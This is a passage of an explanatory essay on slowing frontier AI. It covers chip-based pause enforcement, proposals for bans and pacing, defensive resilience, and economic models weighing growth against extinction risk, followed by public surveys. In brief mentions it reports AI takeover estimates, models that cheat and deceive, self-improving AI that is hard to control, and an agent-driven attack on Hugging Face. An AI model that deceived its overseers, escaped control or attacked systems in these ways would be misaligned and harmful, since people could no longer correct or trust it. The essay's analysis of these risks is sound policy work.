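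Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a way to enforce a pause as well as detect violations. In a January 2025 essay, he described large-scale AI chips that would run only if three international bodies all renewed their permission every week. The permission would cover all such chips or none, so the bodies couldn't abuse their power by shutting down only the chips of a country or company they disliked. But any one of them could stop every AI data centre in the world, including those that hospitals and banks relied on.

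Even reliable detection is useful only if governments can respond in time. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after years of accusing Russia of breaking it, but a secret training run could matter within months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* accuses Anthropic of understating how hard self-improving AI would be to control.

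A pause could also end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Suppose governments stopped large training runs for a year but let companies keep buying chips and improving their methods. If the computing power used for the largest runs would normally quadruple in that year, and efficiency improved at Epoch AI's estimated rate, the first run after the pause could have about 11 times the effective computing power of the last one before it. Advances that would otherwise have come in several steps would come in one, leaving people less chance to learn from intermediate models. To avoid this, governments could also limit chip purchases, which would be expensive, or raise the permitted size of runs gradually and require tests at each stage. Continuous pacing has a smaller version of this problem, because companies never stop using new methods and so have less to catch up on.

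### Slower for a while, or stopped for good?

These proposals are all meant to gain time, but they differ on how long the delay should last and what should end it. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities. He rejects a pause, partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. Under his plan, American companies can start to slow down before China agrees to anything.

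*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition by employees of AI companies, puts international action first. Amodei adopted its phrase in September but added a step his company could take alone.

Christiano thinks the danger is much greater. He sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, but gave his November lectures in a personal capacity. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he stresses that any such number is subjective. He thinks developers should probably slow down now and stay slow until they have the security, governance and risk management to cut their pace sharply later (Christiano and Wiblin). He also calls for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

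Christiano's condition for speeding up again is therefore stricter than Amodei's. Amodei would let development continue as long as safeguards keep pace, while Christiano first wants proof that people could stop it. Christiano also leaves open the possibility that developers may need to stop the current approach altogether, because he doesn't count on any of the available fixes for models that cheat and deceive.

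Others want to ban superintelligent AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw it permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote after Amodei's essay appeared. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 instead called for a ban that governments could lift once the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

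A ban has the advantage of a simple aim, but someone still has to decide which models are too powerful. Companies often learn what a model can do only after training it, so an effective ban would have to stop them well before their models became dangerous. It would therefore have to rely on capability tests or limits on computing power, and would share their weaknesses.

AI developers also disagree about whether people should stay in charge at all. OpenAI would keep AI within human understanding even if the AI were perfectly aligned. Lotz reports that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems, though Amodei has rejected the idea that people should give up their free will to AI. For someone who expects such a handover, a slowdown only has to last until the systems are trustworthy.

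### Strengthening defences instead

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would focus on resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it happens. They doubt that developers can make a model impossible to misuse, because a model often has no information about how its output will be used. A request for a persuasive email to a company's staff may come from its marketing department or from a fraudster. Email filters, bank checks and well-protected accounts can stop the fraudster whichever model he used.

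Their policy would therefore fund defences of this kind, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They also prefer many competing models, including open-weight ones, to a few closely guarded ones, because a society that relies on a few companies suffers more when one of them fails. The attack on Hugging Face gives this view some support, since the company had to use an open-weight model to analyse it.

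Strengthening defences avoids several objections to slowing AI. It doesn't require anyone to have the power to forbid a model, and defences remain useful even if forecasts about AI turn out to be wrong. A country that secures its hospitals' computers does not fall behind if China fails to do the same, and small companies keep their access to AI. However, contractors can still capture the spending by selling governments expensive products that offer little protection.

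In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a broader version of the idea, called differential technological development. He advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, since the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than their speed. For example, a vaccine against an engineered virus helps much more if it exists before the virus does.

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) emphasises strengthening defences over slowing AI development. He favours technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as cleaner indoor air, software with mathematical proofs of its security, and tools that help people judge what they read. He also wants these technologies to be decentralised, so that protection doesn't require a powerful authority. He discussed a worldwide pause on chips only as a fallback.

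The approach works best where defenders can act first and repair is possible, as with most fraud and many cyberattacks. It covers some other risks poorly:

- A single gap may be enough for an attacker. If a million computers have the same flaw and their owners fix 95 per cent of them, 50,000 remain open, which is plenty for a botnet.
- Some harms spread faster than people can install protection. A new pathogen could circle the world in weeks, while fitting schools and hospitals with better air filters takes years.
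- Defences outside an AI company don't help much when the danger comes from models it has not released. Hugging Face, for example, could not have tested the research model behind most of the attack on it.
- A system much more capable than its defenders might find attacks that none of them had thought of. Defenders could use equally capable AI, but they would then depend on its being aligned.
- Resilience doesn't stop people from gradually handing over decisions to AI, because each step may look like a benefit.

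Better defences can also make a slowdown more useful, since a delay gives hospitals and software companies time to install them. OpenAI's staged release of Astra's hacking abilities combines delay with defence. Even a few months' head start could let defenders fix many flaws before other developers' models find them, though it would not help the owners of old machines that nobody maintains.

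## How to weigh the benefits of speed against the risks

Delaying a powerful model gives defenders time to fix flaws, but it also postpones any good the model would do. People on both sides say they want a balance. Economists have tried to calculate it, which requires them to estimate how large the benefits are, how likely a disaster is and how much people care about each.

### When would it be right to stop?

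In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but has a chance δ of killing everyone in each year of use. Society chooses only the number of years, T, for which to use it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors then live at the new level of consumption for good. Expected welfare is proportional to

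W = e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

Here e^(−δT) is the chance that humanity survives, c is consumption per person (1 today), and u(c) is how much people value a year lived at that level, with death counted as zero. Another year of use costs δ × u(c), because everyone might die. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. Society should therefore continue as long as

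g / δ > u(c) / (c × u′(c))

The right-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and annual consumption per person at about $40,000, so the ratio is about six.

With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk is ten, so society should start using the AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them, so the value of a year of life rises. Society should stop using the AI when that value reaches ten.

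How soon that happens depends on the curvature of u, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if utility is logarithmic (a curvature of one), and quarters it if the curvature is two. In the logarithmic case, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, which reaches ten when consumption is 55 times today's. With a curvature of two, it is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption is only 1.57 times today's.

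| Curvature | Years of use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

These results match Jones's own. He says his risk figures are "completely made up", and the answer is very sensitive to them. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the left-hand side is five, and society should not use the AI at all, whatever the curvature. With 10 per cent growth, the threshold is a yearly risk of about 1.7 per cent, and nobody can measure the risk from AI well enough to say whether it is above or below that.

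### Why the answer depends on how fast money loses its value

The next table shows how much people value a year of life at different levels of consumption, using the same formulas.

| Consumption | Logarithmic utility | Curvature of two |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times today's | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times today's | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 7.0 |

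If utility has a curvature of two, even infinite wealth raises the value of a year of life by only a sixth, so someone with those preferences should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to get it. In a richer version of the model, the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, so people would eventually get much of that gain anyway. This lowers the highest acceptable risk for infinite wealth to about 7 per cent. With logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of one, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists mostly work with a curvature above one.

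The limits are much higher if AI also lengthens life. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent and halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. With a curvature of two, the acceptable one-time risk of extinction rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so people can weigh them directly against the risk of dying. Someone who doubts that AI will do much for medicine should therefore accept far less risk than someone who expects it to cure most diseases, even if they agree about everything else.

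Jones leaves out safety research, which could make it better to wait until the risk has fallen. Houlden added pauses to the model in a follow-up, also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Why irreversible harm favours gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a new technology should spread through the economy, one sector at a time. In their model it improves faster than the old technology but may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether such a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. A sector should adopt the technology when

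extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

In one example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a new technology will cause a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back to the old one. The chance that a disaster is still coming falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40 years. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add the others later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent.

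If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. The damage in the model grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-improving technology can do more harm. It will also be so valuable in later decades that a few years' delay sacrifices only a small part of the total benefit. By the model's formula, a sector in which the damage would be three times its output should wait about 35 years in the slower case and 48 in the faster one.

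The case for going slowly weakens or reverses under other assumptions:

- If every sector could switch back, the right-hand side would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it outperforms the old one.
- If the damage would be smaller than the output, a faster-improving technology should spread faster, although still gradually.
- If regulators can prevent the harmful uses, faster adoption can be best.
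- If people learn about the dangers mainly by using the technology, it may be worth trying it early in a few sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this case to later research.

Companies will tend to adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many scenarios, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability can't work for extinction, because no one would survive to claim damages.

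Acemoglu and Lensman's model deals with the use of a technology, but some of AI's dangers arise earlier, during development. For example, slower adoption by hospitals or banks would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

### What waiting is worth

Part of the case for gradual adoption is option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Suppose a new AI system is worth 100 points if safe and does 1,000 points of damage if dangerous, and there is a 5 per cent chance it is dangerous. Releasing it now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45 points. If the developer waits a year, the benefit falls to 90 points, but tests reveal whether the system is safe. Waiting and then releasing it only if it is safe is worth 0.95 × 90, or 85.5 points.

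| Situation | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The damage is permanent, and the year reveals the truth | 45 | 85.5 |
| The damage is permanent, and the year reveals nothing | 45 | 35.5 |
| People can stop the damage at a cost of 50, and the year reveals the truth | 92.5 | 85.5 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the mistake would be hard to undo and people would learn something from the delay. The tests don't have to be perfect, though. In the first situation, waiting is worthwhile if the tests catch at least 19 per cent of dangerous systems and never reject a safe one.

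*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing. Restraint now preserves the option of stopping later, but some dangers become visible only as the technology advances. According to the paper, the 2023 call for a pause now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack supports the point about learning by doing, since it taught researchers how large groups of agents can behave, though another company suffered the harm.

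People can also use the time to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a developer that must keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1 per cent a month and reach each capability milestone no more than a year late. His scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The developer can meet both conditions only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes.

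One plan is to do only safety research at first and then follow the original development path. This plan requires productivity somewhat above that minimum. It would leave an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, and customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. But as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk, so a regulator would have to promise both conditions without knowing whether anyone could meet them.

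### The costs of delay

Nick Bostrom thinks people who treat delay as the safe choice overlook the deaths that occur in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.75 per cent chance of killing everyone alive. If it could prevent only one death in a hundred, the equivalent risk would be less than 0.01 per cent.

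Delay can also prolong poverty. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that about 800 million people lived on less than $3 a day. Someone living on $2 a day whose income grew as fast as the economy would reach $3 in about 20 years at 2 per cent annual growth, and in about four years at 10 per cent.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he thinks, they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

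(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. The conclusion depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Waiting still makes sense while safety work lowers the risk quickly enough. Suppose launching now carries a 50 per cent risk and each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Under Bostrom's assumptions, about one person in 40 dies in each year of waiting. His simple model then implies waiting a little over nine years, until the risk is about 19 per cent. After that, the ordinary deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the gain in safety.

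In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers learn most once they have the system to study. This works only if the system does little harm before deployment, and the attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that it would.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who gives them much weight will accept only a far smaller risk. Existing people may also care about more than their own lifespan. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter objects that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end.

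### Could faster growth make extinction less likely?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) argues that faster technological progress typically lowers the chance that humanity ever goes extinct. It shortens the time people spend at each dangerous stage of technology. It also makes them richer, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

Suppose that existing dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, carry a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent until technology ends them in 100 years. During that time, people make five new inventions, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction. The table shows what happens if technology advances twice as fast.

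| | Normal pace | Double pace, each invention equally risky | Double pace, each invention twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from existing dangers | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Risk from new inventions | 9.6% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| Total risk | 18.2% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Doubling the pace of invention reduces the total risk if haste makes the inventions no more dangerous, but raises it if haste makes them twice as dangerous. A later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), makes the general point that faster growth raises the risk of new experiments if that risk increases more than proportionally with their pace.

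The argument is therefore a good reason not to stop technological progress altogether, since new technology could reduce dangers that already exist. It is a weaker reason to rush frontier AI, because OpenAI's quick restart of its cyber tests in July suggests that taking the same step faster can make it more dangerous. Aschenbrenner and Trammell allow for such cases, but they write in their 2024 abstract that only sufficiently extreme policy failures, or a sufficiently large direct effect of speed on risk, would cancel the benefit.

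*Summary: High risk, low reward* reports that the philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the argument, which assumed that risk rises with consumption. He thinks the most worrying risks come from technology. If he is right, people have less reason to expect danger to fall as they get richer.

### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a mild version, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective precautions against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

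The mild version fits the models well, since Acemoglu and Lensman also find that possible irreversible damage justifies caution. But it gives little guidance on how much caution is enough, because people must still decide which precautions are cost-effective.

The strong version of the precautionary principle, which forbids an action until it is shown to be safe, fails if people apply it consistently. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that it can forbid every available choice, because regulation and inaction also carry risks. Nobody can show that delaying AI is safe for a patient whose cure might depend on it, and that patient's death would be as irreversible as any harm from AI.

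In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle, under which people should avoid the worst outcome when they cannot assign reliable probabilities, that outcome is unacceptable, and caution would require giving up little they care about. The first two conditions fit the danger of losing control of AI. The third holds for a healthy person who mainly expects better software, but not for someone with a fatal disease. Whether it holds also depends on what people delay. Postponing a system that could design its own successors may do patients little harm if existing models can still help researchers find drugs.

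Extinction still differs from other irreversible harms because it would leave nobody to correct the mistake of going too fast. This strengthens the case for caution, since the survivors of too long a delay could speed up.

### What no model decides

The models above add up gains and losses across everyone, but people differ greatly in how much they stand to gain. In Jones's model with a curvature of two, 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, a person with average American consumption should want 4.5 years of AI use. Someone who consumes half as much should want about 11 years, and someone who consumes twice as much should want none. Bostrom also finds that people who are old, ill or poor should prefer an earlier launch. The wealthy people who lead AI companies and governments may therefore misjudge how much risk others would accept, and they could be too cautious as well as too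 reckless.

It also matters who receives the gains. If the poorer person's consumption grew by only 2 per cent a year while the risk stayed at 1 per cent, that person should also want no AI use. This could happen even with average growth of 10 per cent if most of the money went to shareholders.

Even if the gains were divided fairly, the problem of consent would remain. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but nobody has asked most of the world's people whether they accept the risk from AI. A government can decide for citizens who can vote it out, but the risk also falls on children and people in other countries, who cannot. A model also cannot determine how bad extinction is compared with many separate deaths. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population, and notes that many people would disagree.

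Surveys, mostly from the United States, show roughly what people want. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty per cent wanted it to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Nine per cent wanted it to develop capabilities as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules.

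In a Pew Research Center survey in August 2024, 58 per cent of Americans said they were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 per cent were more concerned that it would go too far. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

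All three surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and their wording may have influenced the answers. Gallup's question combined safety with data security, which many people want for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Gallup told respondents that the rules could mean slower development, but not what slower development could lead to, such as a later cure for a disease. The surveys are good evidence that most Americans would accept some delay for the sake of safety, but much weaker evidence of how long a delay people would accept if it also postponed a treatment that they or their families needed.
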